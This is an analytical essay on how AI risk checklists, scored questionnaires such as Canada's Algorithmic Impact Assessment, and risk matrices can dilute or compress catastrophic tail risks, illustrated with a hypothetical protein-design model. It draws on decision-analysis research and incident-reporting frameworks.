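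A list can therefore exaggerate the probability of a catastrophe while giving it too little weight, and the two errors would cancel out only by luck. The exaggeration depends on the pandemic having its own line. If the official includes it under "other harms" with a dozen different events, they all share the starting probability of a single line. The items on most checklists are also not mutually exclusive, since a system can both leak data and put people out of work, so Fox and Clemen's result applies to them less directly than the experiments on weights do.

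### Importance depends on what is at stake

An item's weight should reflect the gap between the best and worst outcomes it covers, but people often choose weights by how important each topic is in general. The official might say that safety is twice as important as privacy, but this has no definite meaning. If the worst safety failure is ten deaths from missed appointments for the booking system and a million deaths for the protein-design model, the gap is 100,000 times as wide for the model. For someone who counts every death the same, the weight of safety relative to privacy should then also be 100,000 times as large for the model, provided that the worst privacy failure is the same for both systems, so "twice as important" can't be right for both.

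Decision analysts call the failure to adjust weights to the range of outcomes range insensitivity. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports an experiment that varied the range and compared the change in people's weights with the change that theory requires. People adjusted too little with both methods tested, and the error was larger with the direct ratio method, in which people compare the importance of attributes, than with a regression procedure, which infers the weights statistically. Letting people rely on an intuitive idea of the range didn't produce better weights.

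This is a serious problem for a general-purpose checklist, because its designers have to set the weights before they know what systems people will assess, and they will probably have ordinary products in mind. Their weight for safety may suit those products but be far too small for a model that could contribute to a pandemic.

The standard remedy is swing weighting. The assessor writes down the best and worst outcome for every item, then imagines a system with the worst outcome on all of them. She chooses the item she would most want to move, or "swing", from worst to best, and gives that change 100 points. She then gives points to every other swing in proportion to how much it matters to her compared with the first.

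In the official's case, the worst outcomes might be a pathogen that kills a million people and a leak of a million patient records. She would fix the pathogen first. If she thinks the leak is as bad as 100 deaths, its swing is worth 1/10,000 as much, or 0.01 points to the pathogen's 100. Swing weighting doesn't guarantee that the catastrophe comes first, because the probabilities still matter. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of the pathogen and a 10% chance of the leak, the expected losses are 0.01 and 0.001 points, so the pathogen deserves ten times as much concern. If the chance of the pathogen were 1 in a million, the leak would deserve ten times as much.

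A practical weakness of this scoring method is that someone who has just given 100 points to a million deaths may feel uncomfortable giving a privacy disaster 0.01, and write 20 instead. This is the same tendency to rank harms without expressing how far apart they are. Writing down the worst outcomes at least makes the mistake easier for a colleague to spot.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Canadian government has used additive scoring for years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for federal departments that automate administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit or a permit. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

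| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I ("little to no impact") covers scores up to 25%, Level II ("moderate") up to 50%, Level III ("high") up to 75%, and Level IV ("very high") everything above that. Higher levels bring stricter requirements.

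The questions about impact cover rights, health, economic interests, ecosystems and whether the effects are reversible. They can't put a system in either of the top two levels by themselves. A system with the worst possible answer to every one of them, and no points elsewhere, would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, and its official rating would be "moderate impact". A system with no points for impact and the maximum in every other area would score 69% and be rated "high impact". Real systems won't be this lopsided, because a system that can do great harm will usually also get points for its type of decision or its sensitive data.

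Irreversibility is prominent in Canada's definitions of the levels. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes Level I decisions as often having "reversible and brief" effects and Level IV decisions as often having "irreversible and perpetual" ones. A draft revision, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), also includes reversibility in all four definitions.

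The questionnaire itself, however, has only one question on reversibility and one on duration, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). If each is worth the average for the impact area, together they account for about 3% of the total. A decision with permanent effects could therefore end up in Level I or II, even though it doesn't fit the definition of either. The same text has two questions about harm to ecosystems, one about running the system and one about its decisions, which is as many as reversibility and duration get combined.

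Good practice in other areas can lower the score further. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation through consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that gets at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 140 risk points is at 83% of the maximum, in Level IV, but the deduction brings it down to 119 points, or 70%, in Level III. Under the 2023 directive, the department's own deputy head can then approve it without going to the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The measures that earn the deduction, such as audit trails and privacy assessments, are worthwhile, but many do not affect how bad the worst outcome could be.

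Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option. Being unsure whether a harm is reversible would therefore presumably get the same score as being confident that it is.

Canada's tool is for decisions about individual clients, and a protein-design model that makes no such decisions would fall outside it, so the tool's scoring doesn't show that Canada has overlooked pandemics. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a more typical case, a system that helps officers manage a backlog of claims. The system had 30 risk points and a Level I rating, which required no peer review. Sensitive data may be a decent proxy for possible harm in systems like this, but that proxy would fail if another government copied the scoring method for a broader assessment framework.

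### The human rights risk index

A proposal for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, avoids much of this problem. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, wrote it at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In the proposal, a project team considers 40 possible harms and calculates a separate risk index for each one that might apply:

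risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

Gravity runs from 1 for minor harm to 4 for catastrophic harm, and likelihood runs from 1 for "unlikely" to 4 for "very likely". The number of people adds 0.5 for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than a million. An index of 5 or less is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

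The team never adds the indices together. Its general approach to the whole project follows the highest index, so a catastrophic harm can't disappear among 39 trivial ones. This answers the dilution problem in the 60-item example, although the formula still adds scores within each harm:

| Harm | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, over a million people, unlikely | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | High |
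| Serious but temporary, up to 10,000 people, very likely | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.5 | High |
| Critical, up to 100,000 people, very likely | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | Very high |

An unlikely harm can never score above 7, so its index can't be "very high", however many people it would kill. The practical effect is modest, because the general recommendations for both of the top two levels are full diligence in managing risks and close involvement of the people affected. But only a very high index leads the team to ask whether the risk is unacceptable. For an unlikely harm with a high index, the team also has to confirm with experts and others that the probability really is low. That step would have helped our official, who wrote "unlikely" without checking.

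Leslie and colleagues have a good reason for adding the scores within each harm. They treat the categories as roughly logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the quantity instead of adding a fixed amount. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, adding the scores amounts to multiplying probability by severity.

Adding the scores tracks expected harm only if the steps on the two scales match, and they may not. Ten times as many people adds only half a point, while one step in likelihood adds a full point. If one step in likelihood means ten times the probability, a risk that is ten times less likely but affects a hundred times as many people gets the same index, although its expected harm is ten times as large. For the index to track expected harm, one step in likelihood would have to mean a hundred times the probability. "Unlikely" would then be a million times less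 probable than "very likely", and few people use the words that way.

Leslie and colleagues deliberately gave the number of people affected a smaller role. They call gravity and likelihood the essential elements and the number of people a supplementary one, and they reject reducing human rights to a cost-benefit calculation. This protects a small group that faces a terrible harm, but it also makes the index less sensitive to the difference between a single death and a pandemic, even before the scale reaches its maximum at a million people.

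The Council of Europe adopted the general approach without the formula. Under its voluntary guidance, the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), teams consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each harm. Leslie and colleagues had left reversibility out of their index and postponed it to a later stage of the assessment, but the adopted text includes it in severity from the start.

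The authorities or the project team decide how to combine the four. The Council of Europe suggests numerical methods, risk matrices or rules as options. A team could therefore let the worst harm determine the result, as in the original proposal, or add everything into one total, as in Canada, and follow the guidance either way.

### Lists without scores

This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to the International Science Council's guide or the OECD's framework, because neither uses scores. That is the main objection to blaming additive scoring for what broad frameworks neglect.

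The OECD framework is unscored, but other organisations have used it to build scored tools. Leslie and colleagues drew on it for their first set of questions, one of which provides the number of people used in the risk index. The 2025 text of Canada's questionnaire refers users to the framework for two questions about the type of model, in an area worth up to 15 points. An unscored list can therefore influence which topics later receive points, even if the OECD never intended that.

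When an official uses an unscored list as it stands, it can dilute severity only through how she divides her attention. If she has two eight-hour days for the Council's 74 criteria and divides her time evenly, each gets about 13 minutes, which is plenty for the data format but very little for the pathogen. The Council's statement that no single consideration should take priority might encourage her to divide her time this way. But if she spends only a minute on each of 54 irrelevant items, as the Council would allow, she has about 45 minutes for each of the remaining 20.

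The closest experimental evidence is about money and consumption. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports four studies in which people's tendency to spread their choices across options depended on how they grouped those options. The studies covered dividing money among beneficiaries, spreading enjoyable experiences over time and choosing from a menu. For instance, if a charity's donors see one local cause and four foreign ones, the foreign causes may get more money in total than if they appeared as a single option. An official might divide a fixed number of hours among questions in a similar way.

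Fox and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker among people with more experience of telling the options apart, and among people whose preferences were stronger or came to mind more easily. A biosecurity specialist would probably go straight to the pathogen question and stay on it, while a generalist, whom broad checklists are meant to help, would be more likely to spread her time evenly.

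This evidence is suggestive at best, because these participants were not assessing a technology and the studies didn't measure how long anyone thought about a risk. Researchers could test the effect directly and fairly easily by giving officials the same description of a protein-design model, with the pathogen question listed among either five others or 73. They could then compare how long officials spend on that question and what they recommend.

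## How severity scales put unlike disasters in one box

An assessor can lose information about severity when she converts a number of deaths into a level, before adding any scores together. The usual tool for this step is a risk matrix, a grid with levels of severity along one side and levels of likelihood along the other.

### One death ranked above a billion

Suppose the health ministry draws up a 5 by 5 matrix. For each hazard, the official goes through four steps:

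1. She picks a severity level. Level 1 is a minor injury, level 2 an injury that costs a day's work, level 3 a stay in hospital, level 4 a permanent disability, and level 5 one or more deaths.
2. She picks a likelihood level. Level 1 is a yearly chance below 1%, level 2 is 1% to 10%, level 3 is 10% to 30%, level 4 is 30% to 70%, and level 5 is anything higher.
3. She finds the cell where the two levels meet and multiplies them, which gives a score from 1 to 25.
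4. She reads off the priority. The ministry deals with the highest scores first.

Risk A has a 50% chance each year of killing one person. Its severity is 5 and its likelihood is 4, so it scores 20. Risk B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a billion people. Its severity is also 5 and its likelihood is 1, so it scores 5. The ministry would deal with A first, although B's expected harm is 200,000 times as large. A's is half a death a year and B's is 100,000 deaths a year. B scores the same as a minor injury that is almost certain to happen every year.

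This is range compression, the loss of information when very different magnitudes receive the same or nearly the same score. It happens here on both scales. A is 5,000 times as likely as B but its likelihood level is only four times as high, which favours B. The severity scale disadvantages B far more, because one death and a billion deaths both get a 5.

The open-ended top level also hides improvements. If a safety measure cut B's death toll from a billion to a thousand, the score would still be 5, and the ministry would have no reason, based on the score, to pay for it.

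### Top levels in real standards

The ministry's severity scale is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, has four severity categories. The worst, "catastrophic", starts at a single death, a permanent total disability, an irreversible and significant environmental impact, or a loss of $10 million, and has no upper limit. This is reasonable for most military equipment, since a fault like bad brakes on a truck won't kill a million people.

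The standard's matrix turns severity and probability into one of four risk levels:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

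"Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. In the matrix's "improbable" row, a disaster that kills a billion people gets the same "medium" rating as a marginal accident, which can be an injury that makes someone miss one day of work. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a "serious" or "high" risk, but a "medium" risk doesn't need this agreement. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reproduces an earlier version of the matrix, which rated improbable catastrophes "medium" but improbable marginal accidents "low".

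The Department of Defense considers the probability of a software failure very hard to estimate, so it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. Software that controls dangerous hardware by itself and could cause a catastrophe needs the most thorough analysis and testing, however unlikely a failure seems. This helps with unlikely disasters, but one death and a billion deaths are still in the same severity category.

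*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) recommends building AI risk frameworks on this military standard, partly because it covers failures of whole systems, while many methods for hardware look only at failures of parts. Khlaaf multiplies probability by severity to get a risk index, and draws on an earlier adaptation of the standard that redefined the severity categories for language models. A company that redefines the categories can add levels above a single death, which the military wording lacks. The standard allows other definitions with formal approval.

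A scale with more numbers still has a ceiling. NIST's guide to risk assessment for information systems, SP 800-30, has an impact scale from 0 to 100. If one death gets at least 1 point on such a scale, no disaster can count for more than 100 times as much. If a billion deaths got 100 points and other death tolls were scored in proportion, one death would get a ten-millionth of a point.

Adding more levels at the top of a severity scale helps. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives 1 to 10 deaths as an example of a severity band, which leaves room for further bands above it. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) "strongly recommend" matrices to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, but only "encourage" checklists. They focus on catastrophic risk, which they loosely define as harm on the scale of several million deaths or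 severe disruption of the global order. Companies that follow their advice would need many bands above 1 to 10 deaths. If a company's top level started at one death, it would include every catastrophic risk, and the matrix could rank those risks only by likelihood.

### What Cox proved about the grid

The risk analyst Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that some of the trouble comes from the grid itself. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains the argument. It assumes that a risk's size is its probability *p* times its severity *s*, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

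If the size of a risk is its probability *p* times its severity *s*, risks of the same size lie on a curve. For example, the curve *ps* = 0.2 includes a risk with probability 0.2 and severity 1, and another with probability 0.5 and severity 0.4. No grid can follow this curve, because it slopes downwards and the borders of the cells are all horizontal or vertical. Some risks of equal size will therefore always fall in different cells, and some of unequal size will fall in the same cell.

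Since a perfect matrix is impossible, Cox looked for one that meets three modest conditions. Red cells have the highest priority and green cells the lowest:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Between-ness: if probability and severity both rise steadily, a risk can't pass from green to red without going through some other colour.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size have the same colour, at least where red and green are concerned.

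He proved that in any matrix that meets all three, every cell in the lowest likelihood row and the lowest severity column is green, and no cell in the second-lowest row or column is red. For a 3 by 3 or 4 by 4 matrix with three colours, only one colouring is left. In the 4 by 4 case it looks like this:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
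| 3 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

The bottom row, where tail risks fall, is green all the way across, so Risk B would get the lowest priority even in a matrix that meets these conditions. The lowest likelihood level extends down to zero, so even its most severe cell includes risks that are close to zero and smaller than some risks in other green cells. Under weak consistency, that cell therefore cannot be red.

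A matrix designer can avoid this result by setting minimum values for the levels. If the lowest likelihood level starts at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and a severity level starts at a million deaths, every risk in that cell has an expected harm of at least 100 deaths a year. The designer could then colour the cell red without breaking the rule.

Many matrices in use don't meet even the basic conditions. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, found that most of the papers it examined contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

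### When a coin toss does better

According to Cox's abstract, which the risk practitioner Talbot summarises, a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Many of the other pairs tie. More alarmingly, a matrix can do worse than random choice when the more severe hazards tend to be the less probable ones.

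The proof uses a 2 by 2 matrix that rates a hazard "high" if both its probability and its severity are high, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is. Suppose that "high" starts at 0.5 on both scales, and that every hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is then "medium", and its size (probability times severity) is 0.065. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is "low", but its size is 0.14, more than twice as large. Under these assumptions, every "low" hazard is larger than every "medium" one, so putting the "medium" hazard first is always wrong, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

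This result doesn't apply to every matrix, because it depends on an exact and rather artificial pattern. But Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect a looser negative correlation between probability and severity in many, if not most, uses of matrices, partly because people have already worked to make the worst hazards rare. A broad AI checklist that covers both data leaks and pandemics probably has this correlation too.

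Vatanpour and colleagues tested the warning on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The most common infection was about a million times as frequent as the rarest, and frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. The matrix still did better than Cox's result might suggest, since every infection rated "medium" had a larger calculated risk than every infection rated "low". The researchers found a wrong ranking only after they added four made-up data points from a curve they had fitted to the real ones.

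The test still showed clear range compression. The largest risk in the "low" category was 1,000 times the smallest, even though the levels were logarithmic. That category included both HIV and the TT virus, a very common infection that the researchers gave their lowest severity level. The test was small, its severity figures were based on judgment, and none of its hazards was comparable to a disaster that kills a billion people.

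### Level numbers are only labels

The levels of a risk matrix usually form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distance between them. "Catastrophic" is worse than "serious", but labelling them 5 and 4 doesn't establish how much worse. Krisper includes this among 24 problems with risk matrices, which range from the choice of factors to the final decision. If 3 stands for "high" and 2 for "moderate", multiplying them is as meaningless as multiplying the words, but the numbers make the mistake harder to notice.

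The numbers assigned to severity and likelihood levels can determine which hazard ranks first. Suppose one hazard has severity level 5 and likelihood level 1, and another has severity level 2 and likelihood level 3. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, multiplying severity by likelihood gives scores of 5 and 6, so the second hazard ranks first. Krisper also lists a numbering of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps the levels in the same order. With those numbers the scores are 16 and 8, so the severe but unlikely hazard ranks first, even though the information about both hazards is unchanged. Some likelihood scales start at 0, which would give the severe hazard a score of 0 whatever its toll.

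A ranking can come out backwards even without negative correlation. Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses the older version of the military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably count as "frequent". The small spills are "negligible", which makes the risk "medium", while the weekly spill is at least "marginal", which makes it "high". Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly spill.

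Two of the other problems are especially relevant to catastrophes. People tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so an assessor may hesitate to use even the top level. To counter this, Krisper suggests adding a still more extreme level, which could also be used for a pandemic. A single cell also can't show uncertainty. If an expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe between 0.5% and 40%, that range covers four of the ministry's five likelihood levels, but the official has to choose one.

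Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, which use ranges of real values and simulate the outcomes. He concedes that analysts using these methods can still leave out an important factor, and that they may have to wait years to find out whether an estimate was any good.

### The case for keeping matrices

Matrices are cheap and quick, and people without statistical training can fill them in together. Talbot (2018) says they can be very effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop, though he accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep using matrices, because they think one can start a useful discussion about what might go wrong and how well an organisation has prepared for it, provided the result informs the decision rather than replacing it.

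This is a fair defence of using a matrix, particularly for AI, where experts can't agree on the probabilities a full quantitative model needs. But it doesn't justify ending the severity scale at one death. Adding a few levels takes almost no effort, and the workshop would probably have a better discussion if a billion deaths had its own row.

### Logarithmic levels

Levine (2012) argues in *Improving risk matrices* that logarithmic scales for likelihood and consequence, where each level is a fixed multiple of the one below, ease some of the limitations of ordinary matrices.

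Suppose the ministry makes each level of severity and likelihood ten times the one below it. Severity level 1 now covers 1 to 9 deaths, level 2 covers 10 to 99, and so on up to level 10, which starts at a billion and can be the last because the world has fewer than ten billion people. Likelihood level 4 is a yearly chance of 10% or more, level 3 is 1% to 10%, level 2 is 0.1% to 1%, and level 1 is 0.01% to 0.1%.

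The table applies both scales to Risks A and B, and to a Risk C with a 1% yearly chance of killing 1,000 people:

| | Risk A | Risk C | Risk B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.5 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Score on the first matrix | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Logarithmic levels (severity, likelihood) | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 10, 1 |
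| Levels multiplied | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| Levels added | 5 | 7 | 11 |

The first matrix ranks the three risks in exactly the wrong order. The official can rank them correctly with the logarithmic levels, but only if she adds the levels. If she multiplies them, as people usually do with a matrix, C ranks above B, although B's expected harm is 10,000 times as large.

As in the human rights index, adding logarithmic levels amounts to multiplying probability by severity. Each extra point in the sum means roughly ten times the expected harm, so the four points between C and B represent a factor of 10,000. The product of the levels doesn't track expected harm in this way, and the problem is worse for rarer risks. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is one level lower, at level 0. A billion deaths at that likelihood would score 0 if the levels were multiplied and 10 if they were added, though the expected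 harm would be around 10,000 deaths a year.

The sums are still rough. Each level covers a tenfold range, so two risks with the same sum can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm, and a risk with a slightly lower sum can be the larger one. That is a big error by most standards, but it is small compared with the error in the first matrix, which ranks two risks in the wrong order even though their expected harms differ by a factor of 200,000.

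The official could avoid much of this error by writing down her actual estimates and using the formula to choose the cell. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a similar approach in Alberta, Canada, where drinking water safety plans assign numerical scores to frequency and consequence, and a fixed formula converts the scores into a position in the matrix.

### How well people read a matrix

A better scale helps only if people understand it, and even experts find logarithmic scales hard to read. In one survey of ecologists, 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both scales were logarithmic. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), which cites that survey, reports two randomised experiments with members of the British public that tested which designs work best. The matrices showed one or two flood risks, and each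 level of likelihood or impact was five times the level below.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrices, then answered 18 questions about comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced the impact most. People with the standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and people with the text averaged 7.21, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only people with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high end scored significantly higher than the text group, and their average was only slightly higher, at 7.75.

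In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, some participants saw levels labelled 1 to 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The second set of labels raised the average number of correct answers from 7.61 to 10.39. The improvement remained when the researchers left out the questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which the new labels made easier to answer. So the new labels seem to have helped people think in proportions, though they still got more than 40% of the answers wrong.

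People did slightly worse with the new labels when they only had to read off a level, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar. The researchers also warn that people who already use matrices may respond differently. Even so, this is the best evidence available that a simple change to a matrix makes differences in severity easier to see. But the new scale is still far too short for Risk B, because five levels, each five times the one before, span only a factor of 625. Going from one death to a billion in fivefold steps would take 14 levels, and nobody in these experiments had to read a scale that long.

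Colouring the matrix may undo some of the benefit. A leaflet from the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre describes further studies in which people favoured measures that moved a risk from one colour to another. Those who were best with numbers were the most likely to do so. A ministry with this habit would rather turn a small yellow risk green than make a red risk a thousand times less deadly, if the red risk stayed red. The Centre advises against using colour in a matrix meant to inform rather than persuade.

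## How unlikely and unmeasured events drop out

A risk matrix requires both a likelihood and a severity. For an event that has never happened, an assessor may have nothing to base the likelihood on, and how she handles the missing estimate can decide the result.

### From missing data to low priority

Suppose the health ministry official has fixed her severity scale, so that a pandemic has its own level. She still has to estimate how likely it is that the protein-design model will help someone cause one. She might go about it like this:

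1. She looks for past cases and finds none.
2. She looks for a measurement that could stand in for them. She can test whether the model gives useful advice on pathogens, but there is no agreed way to turn a test result into a yearly chance of a pandemic.
3. She enters "rare", since the event has never happened, or leaves the cell blank.
4. "Rare" puts the pandemic in the bottom row of the matrix. A blank counts as zero, or drops the pandemic from the ranking altogether.
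5. The ministry spends its testing budget on the hazards at the top of the ranking, so a year later she still has no data on this one.

Because of the last step, the gap doesn't close by itself. Hazards with data attract attention, which produces more data.

NIST warns directly against the third step when it says that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make the risk high or low. It adds that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that people can oversimplify or game the measures they do have. But it advises allocating resources by "assessed risk level and potential impact", and a risk that nobody could assess has no assessed level. The ministry could still move the pandemic up the list because of its potential impact, provided it considers impact separately from likelihood.

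NIST also suggests a quick way to set initial priorities. A system may deserve higher priority if its training data are sensitive or personal, or if its output affects people directly or indirectly. It may deserve lower priority if it interacts only with other computer systems and was trained on non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment. A protein-design model that learned from published protein structures and sends its designs to laboratory software could easily seem to deserve lower priority. Its designs could still affect people indirectly, which points to higher priority, but an official might not notice this unless she had already thought of the pandemic. NIST does warn that systems that don't deal with people can have downstream safety implications, and it recommends regular reassessment.

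### What a clean record proves

The official might defend "rare" by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far. If the yearly chance of an event is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A clean record rules out a value of *p* at 95% confidence if a record that clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The limit is therefore

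*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For ten years, this gives 1 − 0.05<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 26%. Longer records do better, but slowly:

| Years without the event | Yearly chances ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | Above 53% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row is roughly the time since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. None of this is a reason to think the chance of a pandemic is anywhere near 53%. The official has other evidence, such as how hard it is to make a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory. But the case for calling a pandemic "rare" depends almost entirely on that evidence, because the clean record adds very little.

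Counting systems instead of years helps less than it seems to. If 1,000 similar models run for ten years without a disaster, that gives 10,000 model-years, and the upper limit on the yearly risk from a single model falls to about 0.03%. But with 1,000 models at 0.03% each, the yearly chance that at least one causes a disaster is again 26%. The calculation also assumes that next year's models are no more dangerous than last year's.

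### Why past averages are usually too low

Where accidents have happened, the record can still be misleading about their size. Losses are fat-tailed if very large ones are rare but account for much of the total. A standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident kills more than *x* people is *x*<sup>−α</sup>, with one death as the minimum. A smaller α means a fatter tail.

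Suppose α is 1.1. Accidents at least ten times as deadly are then only about 13 times as rare, and the average toll is α/(α − 1), or 11 deaths. More than half of that average comes from the deadliest 0.1% of accidents, which each kill more than 530 people. A record of 100 accidents has a 90% chance (0.999<sup>100</sup>) of including none of these. If it includes none, its average toll will typically be about 5 deaths or less, under half the true average.

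In the other 10% of cases, the record may overstate the average harm. One accident with 10,000 deaths would add 100 deaths to the average of a hundred accidents. So a past average is usually too low and occasionally far too high, and a low average tends to be corrected only when the disaster happens.

If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of the observed data never stabilizes, however much data is collected. The world's population limits the number of deaths, but that limit is so high that the observed average is still unreliable in practice. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and found a tail that fat. Nobody knows whether AI accidents in general follow such a pattern, but a pathogen designed with a model's help would presumably spread through the same population by the same routes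 as other pathogens.

### Calibrating on past incidents

In 2022, the OECD planned a global tracker for risks that had "materialised into incidents or near incidents". It hoped to use the tracker's data, where possible, to calibrate its criteria and help set risk levels.

Calibration here would mean adjusting the criteria until the systems with high ratings are the ones that cause harm. This should work well for frequent harms. If the tracker contains 300 wrongful refusals of benefits, and most come from systems whose users can't appeal, analysts have a good reason to give the right of appeal more weight. But if none of the systems in the tracker has caused a pandemic, analysts would have no reason based on the data to put any weight on a question about pandemics. This would still be true with 10,000 incidents, because a database of past harms can't include a catastrophe before it first happens,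 and nobody would be left to record an extinction.

Near incidents are more useful. Nuclear regulators analyse events at reactors that could have led to a meltdown, and estimate how likely the remaining steps were. For the protein-design model, the equivalent might be a user who obtained a dangerous design but failed to make the protein. This approach only works if someone notices and reports the failed attempt, and analysts would still have to guess the chance of the remaining steps.

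The OECD has since helped by broadening its definitions. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where an event or circumstance "could plausibly lead" to harm. Near misses count as hazards. A "serious AI hazard" could plausibly lead to a death, or to a disruption that exceeds a society's capacity to cope. The official could therefore report the pathogen risk before anyone has died, and she wouldn't need to estimate its probability, because the test is plausibility.

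The definitions are less useful for ranking severity. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. Its effects can be brief and local or widespread and lasting, so one town's emergency and a global pandemic fall in the same category. Still, a category for disasters that haven't happened is an improvement on a list of past harms.

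Such hazards may not end up in the data. The OECD's monitor takes incidents and hazards from the reports of reputable media outlets. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, propose 29 criteria for describing them, seven of them mandatory, and say the monitor will later accept submissions from the public. They chose the 29 from a pool of 88 criteria in four existing sources, including the OECD's classification framework and its portal on product recalls. They kept every criterion that appeared in at least three of the four sources, and kept others only if they added essential details. This favours criteria that earlier lists shared. The framework's stated purpose is also to learn from harms elsewhere and prevent similar ones, which suits repeated failures better than a first one.

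Media reports reflect attention as well as danger. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes and finds that some get a smaller share of coverage over time. A theme's share can fall because the problem is shrinking, because journalists have lost interest, or because another theme has grown faster. Using these shares as likelihoods would mix all three effects.

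Incident reports are probably more useful as warnings than as a source of probabilities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that models may show unexpected capabilities after release and so cause kinds of incident that no audit anticipated, which reporting can then reveal. Warnings need to come early, but late detection is one of the main complaints in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which also describes an open dispute over whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive. In November 2026, after a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST still listed evidence collection and information sharing as areas for future work.

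### Kolt's argument about black swans

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that AI governance as a whole neglects tail events. The term "black swan" comes from Nassim Taleb, who uses it for an event that is outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact and seems explainable afterwards.

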